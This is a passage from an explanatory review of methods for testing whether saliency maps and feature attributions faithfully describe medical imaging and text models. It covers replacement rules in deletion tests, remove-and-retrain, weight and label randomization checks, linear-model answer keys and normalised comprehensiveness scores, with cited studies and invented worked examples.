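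### Four replacement rules on one breast MRI model

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026), Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen measured how much the choice of substitute matters. They used 1,022 scans of single breasts from a public competition, each labeled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They split the scans by patient into 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing.

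Their model was a vision transformer, a network that divides images into patches and uses attention to combine them. It processed each scan as a stack of two-dimensional slices, and a second transformer combined the slices into one prediction. It classified 57% of the test scans correctly. Its AUROC for separating malignant scans from the rest was 0.81, but it found only 53% of the malignant ones.

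The researchers tested seven explanation methods:

- Last-layer attention shows the attention weights in the network's final layer, and attention rollout combines the weights from all layers.
- Grad-SAM, gradient attention rollout and GMAR also use attention, but weight it by gradients, which measure how sensitive the score for one class is to each part of the calculation. GMAR comes in two versions.
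- Grad-CAM gives each of the network's feature grids a single weight, while its variant HiResCAM weights every position in a grid separately.

For deletion, the researchers removed patches in steps of 5%, starting with the highest-ranked, in four different ways. The first two painted the patches black or white, ten standard deviations below or above the mean brightness, which is outside the range of any test scan. The third filled them with the lowest brightness in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, left the pixels unchanged but blocked the chosen patches inside the attention calculation, so they could not influence the prediction.

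These are the deletion scores for the five methods that produce a separate map for each class (lower is better):

| Method | Black | White | Lowest brightness | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
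| GMAR (both versions) | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method scored between 0.346 and 0.358, and a random ranking scored 0.355. A team that used only black patches could have concluded that none of the maps was better than chance. With attention masking, the best two methods scored 0.336 and a random ranking scored 0.512, a difference far larger than the statistical uncertainty.

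Judging by the random row, this is probably because blacking out patches in any order destroyed the prediction, so it hardly mattered which ones went first. The scores are averages over three classes, and a model whose output no longer depended on the scan would average about 0.333. A score of 0.355 is close to that, which suggests that the first few black patches made the output nearly meaningless.

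Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement rule. Their deletion figures support a narrower claim. Gradient attention rollout and Grad-CAM took the top two places under every rule, with overlapping confidence intervals, and HiResCAM came last each time. What changed most was the distance between the methods and chance. (A second table in the study gives GMAR about 0.445 under attention masking instead of 0.412, which would put GMAR last under that rule.)

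The methods' ranking changed more between tests. On insertion with attention masking, Grad-CAM scored 0.637 and gradient attention rollout 0.621. Grad-SAM, which had clearly beaten chance on deletion, scored 0.525, barely above the 0.505 of a random ranking. The maps' appearance did not predict the scores either. Every class-specific map highlighted the lesion in the malignant example that the researchers show.

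Attention masking is probably the fairest of the four rules, since it leaves the remaining pixels unchanged and adds no strange ones. However, it works only on models with attention, and a scan with most of its patches blocked may still be unlike the scans used in training. The study also covers only one, moderately accurate model. As the researchers point out, faithfulness does not depend on accuracy, but a deletion test can measure only a small drop in confidence if the model had little to begin with.

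### Maps for one class and maps for all classes

Last-layer attention and attention rollout are missing from that table because they are class-agnostic, meaning they produce the same map whichever diagnosis the doctor asks about. Grad-CAM and the other gradient methods are class-specific, so they can produce one map of the evidence for "malignant" and another for "benign".

A deletion test tracks the probability of a single class, so it favours maps made for that class. For example, a lump may raise the scores for both "benign" and "malignant" compared with "no lesion", while its ragged edge raises only the "malignant" score. A class-agnostic map may give the lump and the edge equal weight. A class-specific map can rank the edge first, and removing the edge first would lower the malignant probability faster.

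To compare the two groups fairly, Poolpol and colleagues made class-agnostic versions of the gradient methods by averaging each method's maps over the three classes. They also used the absolute values of the gradients, so that evidence for one class would not cancel evidence against another.

| Method | Deletion score, class-specific | Deletion score, class-agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
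| Gradient attention rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| Last-layer attention | none | 0.407 |
| Attention rollout | none | 0.413 |

Grad-CAM does much better than last-layer attention in a direct comparison (0.336 against 0.407), but worse once averaging removes its information about the class. The researchers infer that part of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from this information, not from finding important patches better. The averaging may itself have harmed Grad-CAM, though, and they do not claim that their way of averaging is the best. A doctor who wants to know why the model chose "malignant" over "benign" still needs a class-specific map.

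### Rankings that change with the network

An explanation method that passes a test on one network may fail it on another. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues compared 11 attribution methods in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (2026). They used ordinary photographs and ten medical datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small, standardized images that includes CT slices, retinal scans, tissue samples and skin photographs. They tested the methods on three networks: ResNet-50, a convolutional network; ViT-Base, a vision transformer; and the image half of CLIP, a transformer that learned by matching pictures with captions.

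The researchers ranked the methods on six measures and averaged the ranks. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many noisy copies of an image, came first on ResNet-50 but near the bottom on ViT-Base. Grad-CAM came first on ViT-Base and fourth on ResNet-50. Occlusion, which slides a blank square across the image and records how much the prediction drops at each position, came first on CLIP. CLIP and ViT-Base have the same basic architecture, so the rankings seem to depend on how a network is trained as well as on its design.

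Grad-CAM's rank also varied with the type of image. On ResNet-50, it averaged 2.67 for ordinary photographs but 7.78 for CT, so a developer who picked it because it did well on photographs would have made a poor choice for CT.

These reversals reflect more than faithfulness. Of the six measures, only deletion, insertion and infidelity (the error in predicting how noise will change the output) test it directly. Two others measure how quickly restoring the top-ranked regions of a blurred image brings back the correct prediction, which the researchers classify as localization. The last measures stability, or how much an explanation changes when the image changes slightly, and the methods differed most on this measure. A method could therefore fall in the rankings because it was unstable, even if its removal scores did not get worse. Kowsar and colleagues also included only correct predictions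 by reasonably accurate models, so the rankings may not apply to the mistakes that developers most need to understand.

Deletion and insertion scores again ranked the methods differently. On ViT-Base, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score, 0.525, but its deletion score of 0.138 was about twice the 0.068 of a variant of integrated gradients, and lower deletion scores are better. Grad-CAM's coarse maps included the important region but also a lot of unimportant area.

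### Laboratory values that move together

Correlated inputs cause a further problem, because changing one without the other can create an impossible patient. Haemoglobin and haematocrit both reflect the amount of red cells in the blood, and the haematocrit percentage is normally about three times the haemoglobin in grams per decilitre. Suppose an anaemic patient has a haemoglobin of 7 and a haematocrit of 21, and the tester replaces abnormal results with normal values of 14 and 42. Three invented models calculate an anaemia score in different ways:

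| Model's formula | Score for this patient | Change after replacing haemoglobin only | Change after replacing haematocrit only | Change after replacing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 − haemoglobin | 5 | −7 | 0 | −7 |
| 12 − haematocrit/3 | 5 | 0 | −7 | −7 |
| 12 − 2 × haemoglobin + haematocrit/3 | 5 | −14 | +7 | −7 |

The models give the same prediction for every patient whose haemoglobin and haematocrit are in the usual ratio, so comparing their accuracy on such patients could not distinguish them. The removal test shows which values each formula uses. But the large opposite effects in the last row describe people with a normal haemoglobin and half the normal haematocrit, a combination that no one has. A doctor could wrongly conclude from these effects that a low haematocrit protects this patient.

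Complex models make this worse, because nobody has specified how they should behave outside their training data. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) examines a related test, which shuffles one input among patients and measures the loss of accuracy. Shuffling an input that is correlated with others forces the model to extrapolate, and the resulting predictions depend mostly on how that type of model behaves far from its training data. Earlier simulations had found that such tests overrate correlated inputs, and the paper attributes this to extrapolation.

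One remedy is to choose a substitute that fits the rest of the record, but this can make important inputs look unimportant. For a patient with a haematocrit of 21, a realistic haemoglobin is about 7, which is what the patient already had. Replacing either value alone would then leave the scores of all three models unchanged, so both values would look unimportant even though the scores depend only on them. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) warns that realistic substitutes change what a test measures and can, at worst, break it.

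*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) proposes ways of shuffling that keep the altered records close to real ones, and reports that they are much better at identifying the important variables. However, the important variables in that work are the ones that generated the data. A model may use a correlated substitute for one of them, so identifying them does not establish faithfulness.

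Replacing correlated values as a group avoids both problems in the example. All three models then show the same fall of 7 points, and the altered patient is realistic. However, the test can no longer show which of the two values a model used. Retraining the model without an input also avoids impossible patients, but it tests a new model instead of the original.

Dependence between inputs was also a problem in older work on hospital records. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models*, studied records from two Australian hospitals but did not remove inputs. For a model that predicted whether a ward patient would set off a deterioration alarm within eight hours, they checked whether the top-ranked input matched the vital sign that later triggered the alarm. The match rate ranged from 0.47 to 0.8.

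The 2023 preprint of that study, *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, traces much of the mismatch to administrative inputs, such as length of stay, which cannot trigger an alarm. SHAP explanations of an XGBoost model matched the trigger for 48% of correctly predicted alarms, but in over a third of cases the top-ranked input was administrative. When those cases were excluded, the match rate was between 75% and 80% for every method. If the model did rely on length of stay, the explanations that ranked it first were faithful even though they didn't match the trigger. The match rate therefore measures plausibility, as does overlap with a radiologist's outline.

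In the preprint, the methods agreed on the most important input for more than four in five of the ward patients, but on the top three for fewer than 3%. A companion paper, *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR* (Brankovic, Huang and colleagues, 2023), names dependence between inputs as one cause of the disagreement. Oxygen flow and oxygen saturation, for example, are closely linked, and different models may rely on different inputs from such a group. Since the methods were explaining different models, some of the disagreement could faithfully reflect differences between those models.

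The number of recorded vital signs was also among the top-ranked inputs in several of the models. Deleting a blood-pressure reading should lower that count too, or the record becomes inconsistent. But lowering the count changes a second input, so the tester cannot tell which change affected the prediction.

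## Testing an explanation by retraining, scrambling or a known answer

### Removing inputs and retraining the model

In a removal test, a model's confidence may fall simply because the altered inputs are unlike its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with this by training a new model on the altered data. Their test, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), has five steps:

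1. Train a network, then use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10% of each image with a constant average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed.

The new network was trained on images with blank pixels, so the blanks themselves do not disrupt its predictions. If its accuracy still falls sharply, the removed pixels held information that it could not get from the rest of the image.

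On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, the original network was 76.7% accurate. Blanking out a random 90% of each image's pixels cut its accuracy to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.5%. Most of the drop therefore occurred because the original network had not been trained on images like these, rather than because information was lost.

| Ranking used to remove 90% of pixels | Accuracy after retraining (lower is better) |
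|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% |
| Edge detector, which uses no model | 65.9% |
| Gradient | 66.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% |

The gradient method scores each pixel by how sensitive the output is to it. Guided backpropagation is a variant that discards negative values while passing gradients back through the network. These two methods and integrated gradients all did worse than chance. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients from 15 noisy copies of each image, did far better.

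Part of this gap may come from the test itself. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. For example, if a method marks a nodule's spiky rim precisely, removing the rim leaves a hole with the same spiky shape. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, which leaves few neighbouring pixels for the new network to learn from. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that a map's blurriness biases its ROAR score.

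A larger problem is that ROAR tests a new model. Suppose a model receives both haemoglobin and haematocrit but predicts anaemia from haemoglobin alone. A faithful explanation ranks haemoglobin first. After testers remove haemoglobin and retrain, the new model can use haematocrit instead, so accuracy hardly falls and the faithful explanation gets a poor score. An explanation that ranked both values highest would score better, even though the original model ignored haematocrit. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore treats ROAR as a measure of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset, rather than those used by a particular model.

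Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model differs from the original, but argue that when accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. They checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which were informative about the answer. Without retraining, even the worst possible ranking reduced accuracy quickly and so looked good. With retraining, the same ranking left accuracy level until all 12 uninformative inputs were gone. This confirms that ROAR detects information in data, but not whether a model used it.

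ROAR also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) applied ROAR to brain-wave recordings from people with and without autism. The study removed inputs according to an average map for each group and facial emotion, so its results apply to the group maps and not to the explanation for any one person.

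### Scrambling the weights or the labels

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting from the output, and recomputed the heatmaps along the way. If a heatmap is the same after all the weights have changed, it cannot depend on what the network learned.

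On networks that classified photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, the gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps did not, and neither did guided Grad-CAM maps, which are made by multiplying guided backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector. On a CT scan, such a map might trace the border of a nodule regardless of what the network had learned about cancer.

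With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers scrambled several blocks of layers, but the signs of the scores within it became random. The correlation between the old and new scores dropped to about zero when the researchers kept the signs, but stayed well above zero when they ignored them. A tester who looks only at the brightness of a heatmap could therefore fail a method that would pass if the signs were kept.

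Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels among the training images and trained a network until it gave the shuffled label for over 95% of them, which it could do only by memorising them. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each digit for the network trained on shuffled labels. In their medical illustration, if an explanation stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it explains nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

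If a method passes either test, its maps respond to what the network learned, but they may still describe it wrongly. Even random noise would pass both tests if it were drawn afresh for each network. *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion* applied the weight test to Grad-CAM on four chest X-rays per model and found clear visual differences, which counts as a pass. It describes the check as verifying "model reliability", but the test does not measure whether a model is reliable.

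### The weight test on medical images

The best-known medical application is *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020). The study used 10,675 chest X-rays labelled for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and 14,863 labelled for pneumonia. Its main networks had AUROCs of 0.889 for pneumothorax and 0.936 for pneumonia.

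They tested eight heatmap methods by scrambling all the network's weights and measuring the structural similarity between each method's maps before and after. Structural similarity is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with no structure in common. A method passed if its maps from before and after scrambling were less similar than the trained network's maps for two different X-rays, averaged over 50 random pairs.

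| Method | Pneumothorax: similarity / pass mark | Pneumonia: similarity / pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.250 / 0.239, fail | 0.173 / 0.200, pass |
| SmoothGrad | 0.565 / 0.314, fail | 0.253 / 0.315, pass |
| Integrated gradients | 0.306 / 0.239, fail | 0.230 / 0.212, fail |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 0.567 / 0.501, fail | 0.324 / 0.600, pass |
| XRAI (scores regions instead of pixels) | 0.814 / 0.631, fail | 0.723 / 0.646, fail |
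| Grad-CAM | 0.430 / 0.435, pass | 0.369 / 0.542, pass |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 / 0.359, pass | 0.234 / 0.299, pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 / 0.627, pass | 0.494 / 0.564, pass |

Five methods failed on pneumothorax and two on pneumonia. On pneumothorax, Grad-CAM passed by only 0.005 and guided backpropagation by 0.004, while the gradient method failed by 0.011. Each pass mark was based on only 50 pairs, so a different sample of X-rays could have reversed some of these results. XRAI's failures were much clearer.

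XRAI was also the best of the eight at locating disease. Its overlap score for pneumonia was 0.519, where 1 is perfect. The other seven methods scored below 0.465, the score from using one average of all the radiologists' boxes for every patient. So the method with the most plausible maps was among the least sensitive to what the network had learned.

Arun and colleagues conclude that every method failed at least one of their four criteria, but only the weight test bears directly on faithfulness. Overlap measures plausibility. The other two criteria compare maps from separately trained networks, whose explanations can differ and still be faithful.

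Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) also scrambled the labels in a smaller study of the pneumonia images, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*. Grad-CAM's overlap with the radiologists' boxes fell, but the overlap for the gradient method, smoothed integrated gradients and XRAI did not change significantly. Measuring overlap gives weaker evidence than comparing the maps directly, because a map can change a lot and still cover the same share of a box.

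Later studies have not reproduced the same pattern of failures. Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*, tested six methods on X-rays of the arm and shoulder. Five passed the weight test, including integrated gradients and XRAI, which had failed on both sets of chest X-rays. In *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a study of glaucoma on 148 retinal photographs, the correlation between original and scrambled maps never exceeded about 0.25, so no method failed. That study averaged the scores within large sectors of the eye, whereas the chest X-ray study compared fine structure. Whether a method passes seems to depend on the images, the network and the similarity measure as well as on the method itself.

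Zeng, Perti and colleagues (2025), in *LAYER*, measured the size of the scores instead. Their method explains predictions of back pain from ultrasound by blanking out one layer of tissue at a time. Scrambling the network's weights reduced the average score from 0.125 to 0.0000845. The scores therefore depend on the weights, but a scrambled network may respond weakly to everything. The average also does not show whether the ranking of the tissues changed, and the researchers' conclusions about muscle and fascia depend on that ranking.

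Passing the weight test also doesn't show that a map follows changes in individual predictions. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) altered chest X-rays so subtly that experts struggled to identify the altered ones. They found that popular heatmap methods had weak sensitivity and robustness to these changes.

### When the architecture survives the scrambling

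A sound method can fail the weight test because randomizing the weights does not erase everything about a network. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that guided backpropagation did badly on this test but clearly outperformed several gradient-based methods when the researchers blurred the regions each method highlighted and measured the effect on the prediction.

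One reason is that testers usually scramble from the top down, which leaves the lower layers intact until the end. If those layers do not respond to the ribs in a chest X-ray, the layers above cannot either, whatever their weights, so a faithful map should leave the ribs dark both before and after scrambling. Strong signals from the intact layers also tend to remain influential. Binder and colleagues' theorem applies to two groups with the same number of signals, one group at least ten times as strong as the other. If random weights give the stronger group a positive total, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of matching it.

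Many networks also have skip connections, which copy signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 kinds of object remained strongly correlated with the original scores. A faithful explanation should therefore have stayed similar too.

The similarity measure adds to the problem by giving noisy maps good scores. Binder and colleagues prove that a map of unrelated random values gets close to the best possible score, which helps to explain why noisy gradient maps score so well.

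These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change, or to reject one after partial scrambling. Binder and colleagues still accept that changing a network's behaviour should change its explanation, and recommend using the test only as a yes-or-no check. A tester can scramble every layer and confirm that the predictions have changed before judging the maps. It also helps to compare the result with a ceiling and a floor. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* based its ceiling on the agreement between maps for two halves of its set of trained classifiers, and its floor on the agreement between maps for different images of the same disease. *Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposes averaging out the noise, or replacing the similarity score with a measure of how much more complex the map becomes.

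Even scrambling all of a network's weights leaves its architecture unchanged. Adebayo and colleagues show that a single convolutional layer with random weights responds differently at edges than in uniform areas, because it compares neighbouring pixels. A heatmap of edges could therefore faithfully describe both the trained and the scrambled network. But if the map is the same for both networks, a doctor cannot use it to find out what the trained one learned from patients. This is a good reason to reject the map for that purpose, even if it does not prove the method unfaithful.

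### Scoring an explainer against a linear model

Testers can avoid some of these difficulties by explaining a model whose workings they already know. Logistic regression is a convenient choice because its log-odds are a weighted sum. For a patient with values x₁ to xₙ and a reference patient with values r₁ to rₙ:

log-odds(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

log-odds(r) = b + w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the constant b:

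log-odds(x) − log-odds(r) = w₁(x₁ − r₁) + … + wₙ(xₙ − rₙ)

Each term contains only one input, so the contribution of an input is its weight times its distance from the reference value. Changing that input to its reference value alters the log-odds by exactly this amount, whatever the other inputs are. SHAP averages the same number over every order, and so returns it unchanged. Integrated gradients finds a constant sensitivity of wᵢ and multiplies it by the distance. (Adebayo and colleagues print half this value for integrated gradients, which is a slip, since the contributions would then add up to only half the difference.)

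In an invented model that predicts death in hospital, the reference patient is 60, with a respiratory rate of 18 and a systolic blood pressure of 120. This patient's log-odds of death are −3, a risk of 5%. The patient whose prediction is to be explained is 80, with a respiratory rate of 30 and a systolic blood pressure of 90.

| Input | Weight | Distance from reference | Known contribution | Imprecise explainer | Integrated gradients with a reference of zero |
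|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.05 | +20 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 4.0 |
| Respiratory rate | 0.10 | +12 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Blood pressure | −0.02 | −30 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −1.8 |
| Average error | | | | 0.13 | 2.4 |

The known contributions add up to 2.8, which raises the log-odds to −0.2 and the risk to 45%. The imprecise explainer has an average error of 0.13 and ranks the inputs correctly. Integrated gradients with a reference of zero ranks age first and gives blood pressure the wrong sign. Its arithmetic is correct, but it compares the patient with someone whose age, breathing rate and blood pressure are all zero.

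The explainer must therefore use the same reference as the answer key. It must also explain the log-odds, because contributions to the probability depend on the order in which the inputs change. In this example, the respiratory rate adds 9 percentage points to the risk if it changes first and 25 if it changes last.

A related check, described in *Unifying VXAI* (2025), shifts an input and adjusts the model so that its output stays the same. For example, converting temperature from Celsius to kelvin adds 273.15 to every reading. If contributions are measured from a reference of 37 °C, a reading of 39 °C contributes the same amount in either unit, because the reference shifts with it. If the reference is zero in each unit, the contribution is eight times as large in kelvin, although the model's predictions are identical.

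The formula also explains the odd behaviour of integrated gradients under scrambling. Random weights change the first factor but not the distance from the reference. If the reference is a black image, black areas always score zero and bright ones can still stand out, so the outline of the bird stays visible.

If an explainer fails on a linear model even with the right reference and scale, it has a basic error. Passing is only weak evidence that it will work on a complex network, because linear models have no interactions between inputs. Testers can add interactions to the model, but then there may be no single correct answer, as with Shanklin and colleagues' four-input model.

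### Planting a signal in an image

For images, a tester can plant a signal that determines the label and make sure nothing else in the image predicts it. If the network then classifies new images accurately, it must be using the signal, so a faithful heatmap should highlight it. A radiologist's outline does not guarantee that the network uses the outlined area. Arun and colleagues note, for example, that a chest tube, which suggests a pneumothorax, may lie mostly outside the outline.

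*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) put more than one object into each image and let only one of them determine the label, so a method that merely traced edges would highlight them all. For example, one network learned to name a digit and another to name a shape. The gradient method and guided backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object, and their maps looked different from those of an untrained network. Guided backpropagation therefore passed this version of the test, after failing the one by Adebayo and colleagues. When an image has only one object, similar maps from trained and untrained networks are hard to interpret because both networks may respond to that object.

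A developer could do the same with X-rays by adding a small marker to half of them, chosen at random, and training a network to detect it. This would show whether a heatmap method can reveal that a network relies on a hospital's label or a metal tag. It would be weaker evidence of how the method performs on pneumonia, whose signs can be faint and spread across both lungs. The network may also detect the marker from one corner alone, so a heatmap that highlights only that corner could still be faithful.

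## Comparing an interpretable model's explanations with a black box's

Removal tests are suited to comparing several explanations of one model. But researchers who build an interpretable model usually want to show that its built-in explanations are more faithful than a black box's post-hoc explanations. That comparison involves two models, and a faithfulness score depends on the model as well as the explanation.

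### How the model changes the score

Halving all four numbers in the formula of the invented sepsis model, including the constant, gives a second model:

log-odds = −1 + 1 × (high lactate) + 0.5 × (low blood pressure) + 0.25 × (fever)

Every patient's log-odds are now half what they were, so the two models rank patients identically and have the same AUROC. Both predict a risk above 50% for the same patients, but the second model's predictions are closer to 50%. Lactate still counts for twice as much as blood pressure and four times as much as fever, so the explanation "lactate mattered most" is equally true of both.

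| Patient with all three signs | Original model | Halved model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.818 | 0.679 |
| Risk without lactate | 0.378 | 0.438 |
| Comprehensiveness of "lactate" (higher is better) | 0.440 | 0.241 |
| Risk with lactate alone | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Sufficiency of "lactate" (lower is better) | 0.318 | 0.179 |

Comprehensiveness falls by almost half, to 0.241, which would suggest that the explanation had become less faithful, but sufficiency improves, which would suggest the opposite. A randomly chosen sign also has an average comprehensiveness of 0.241 on the original model, so someone who compared the raw scores would conclude that the best explanation of the halved model was no better than a guess about the original.

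Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, scored the same explanations on four kinds of model. The explanations were passages that people had marked as evidence in six collections of text. RoBERTa, a neural network for text, was the most accurate model, but on five of the six collections the passages were less sufficient for it than for logistic regression or a random forest. Some of this difference may be real, since the models may have relied on different words. But the scores also kept changing during RoBERTa's training after its accuracy had levelled off, so the same passages can score differently on two equally accurate versions of one network.

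Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Faithful to Whom?*, compared RoBERTa with BERT, an older network of similar design. They ranked the words in each text with integrated gradients and masked them in that order until the predicted class changed. The fewer words they had to mask, the higher the faithfulness score, up to 100. On Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not, the networks were almost equally accurate (90.3 for BERT and 90.7 for RoBERTa on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms), but BERT scored 30.4 for faithfulness and RoBERTa 11.8.

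The gap arose mainly because RoBERTa never changed its prediction for 86% of the comments, however many words the researchers masked, compared with 9% for BERT. More than 90% of the comments were harmless, and deleting words from a harmless comment should not make it toxic, so RoBERTa's low score may reflect sensible behaviour. Similarly, blanking out parts of a normal chest X-ray should not produce a diagnosis of pneumonia, so a model that correctly kept predicting "normal" would score poorly.

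Earlier researchers took scores like these as a sign that RoBERTa might be less interpretable than BERT. The revised paper *Robust Infidelity* (Crothers et al., 2023) suggests calling the property these scores measure "sensitivity to iterative masking". It accepts the scores for ranking explanations of a single model but not for comparing models.

### Putting scores on a common scale

Carton and colleagues propose dividing each score by the gap between the model's probability for the full input and its probability for an empty one. In the same notation as the original formulas:

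normalised comprehensiveness = [p(x) − p(x without R)] / [p(x) − p(empty)]

normalised sufficiency = 1 − [p(x) − p(R alone)] / [p(x) − p(empty)]

Higher is better for both measures, and any negative difference counts as zero. In the original sepsis model, the gap is 0.818 − 0.119, or 0.698 before rounding, so lactate's normalised comprehensiveness is 0.440 / 0.698 = 0.63. In the halved model, the gap is 0.679 − 0.269 = 0.410, so it is 0.241 / 0.410 = 0.59. Normalised sufficiency is 0.55 in the original model and 0.56 in the halved one. The small remaining differences between the models come from the curve that turns log-odds into risks. On the log-odds scale, lactate accounts for 57% of the total in both models.

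The formula fails for many low-risk patients. If a patient has only a fever, the original model predicts a 0.182 probability of sepsis and a 0.818 probability of no sepsis. For an empty input, the probability of no sepsis is 0.881. Removing the whole input therefore raises the probability of the predicted outcome, so the gap counts as zero and the formula requires dividing by zero. This is a serious limitation in medicine, because in many datasets most patients do not have the event.

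The number of inputs a model relies on also affects its scores. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two models that each compute a weighted sum of four inputs. Both return 1.0 when all four are present. The first model's weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second's are 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. These weights are exact explanations. Removing the inputs in order of weight, largest first, lowers the first model's output by a running total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which averages 0.75. The second model's output falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which averages 0.90.

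The second model scores higher only because it relies on fewer inputs. Dividing by the gap between a model's outputs on the full and empty inputs does not correct this, since that gap is 1.0 for both models. Designers of interpretable models often limit how many inputs a prediction uses, so this effect will tend to favour these models. Using few inputs may be good, but Edin and colleagues recommend measuring it separately.

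They correct for it by finding the worst and best scores that any ranking could get on a given model and input, then rescaling the worst to 0 and the best to 1. Comparing each score with that of a random ranking takes less computation. *EvalAttAI* (2023), for example, rescales its results so that the random ranking equals 1 for every model.

The table shows the results of applying each correction to the two pairs of models. All four explanations are correct, so a fair scale should give both models in each pair the same score.

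| Scale for comprehensiveness | Sepsis model, original | Sepsis model, halved | Four inputs, spread weights | Four inputs, concentrated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Divided by full-to-empty gap | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Divided by random score | 1.83 | 1.74 | 1.20 | 1.44 |
| Worst ranking = 0, best = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the last scale works for both pairs, but it requires a lot of computation. Ten inputs can be ranked in over 3.6 million ways, so Edin and his co-workers used a search that approximates the limits. The search took about ten minutes per text for the longest inputs. The "best" ranking is also best only on this test.

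In experiments on twelve language models, the highest possible score for short reviews averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. Rescaling often changed the order of the models but rarely changed the order of explanation methods within a model. Some differences between models remained after rescaling, which suggests that some models are harder to explain with existing methods. For example, the best explanation method scored 0.75 on a BERT network trained on film reviews and 0.44 on a RoBERTa network trained on the same reviews.

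A difference between models can also depend on how the tester removes inputs. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (Zhao and Aletras, 2024) found that, on French tasks, explanations of a French-only network had 1.51 times the normalised comprehensiveness of a random ranking, compared with 1.06 times for a multilingual network. When they instead used the partial removal method from their 2023 work, both figures were 1.10.

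### SAP-ViT against a standard vision transformer

*SAP-ViT* (Zhang, Nejdl and Tang, October 2026) is typical of how researchers compare an interpretable model with a black box. It modifies a vision transformer so that the prediction is a sum over patches of the image.

A standard vision transformer turns each patch into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and updates the embeddings layer by layer. An extra embedding that belongs to no patch gathers information from the whole image, and the network makes its prediction from that one alone. SAP-ViT makes its prediction from the patch embeddings instead. After the last layer, a small network gives each patch a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The score for a diagnosis is then:

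score = constant + sum over patches of (patch weight × patch evidence for that diagnosis)

The network calculates a patch's evidence for a diagnosis by combining the patch's final embedding with a set of numbers learned for that diagnosis. Training penalizes the network for spreading its weight over many patches.

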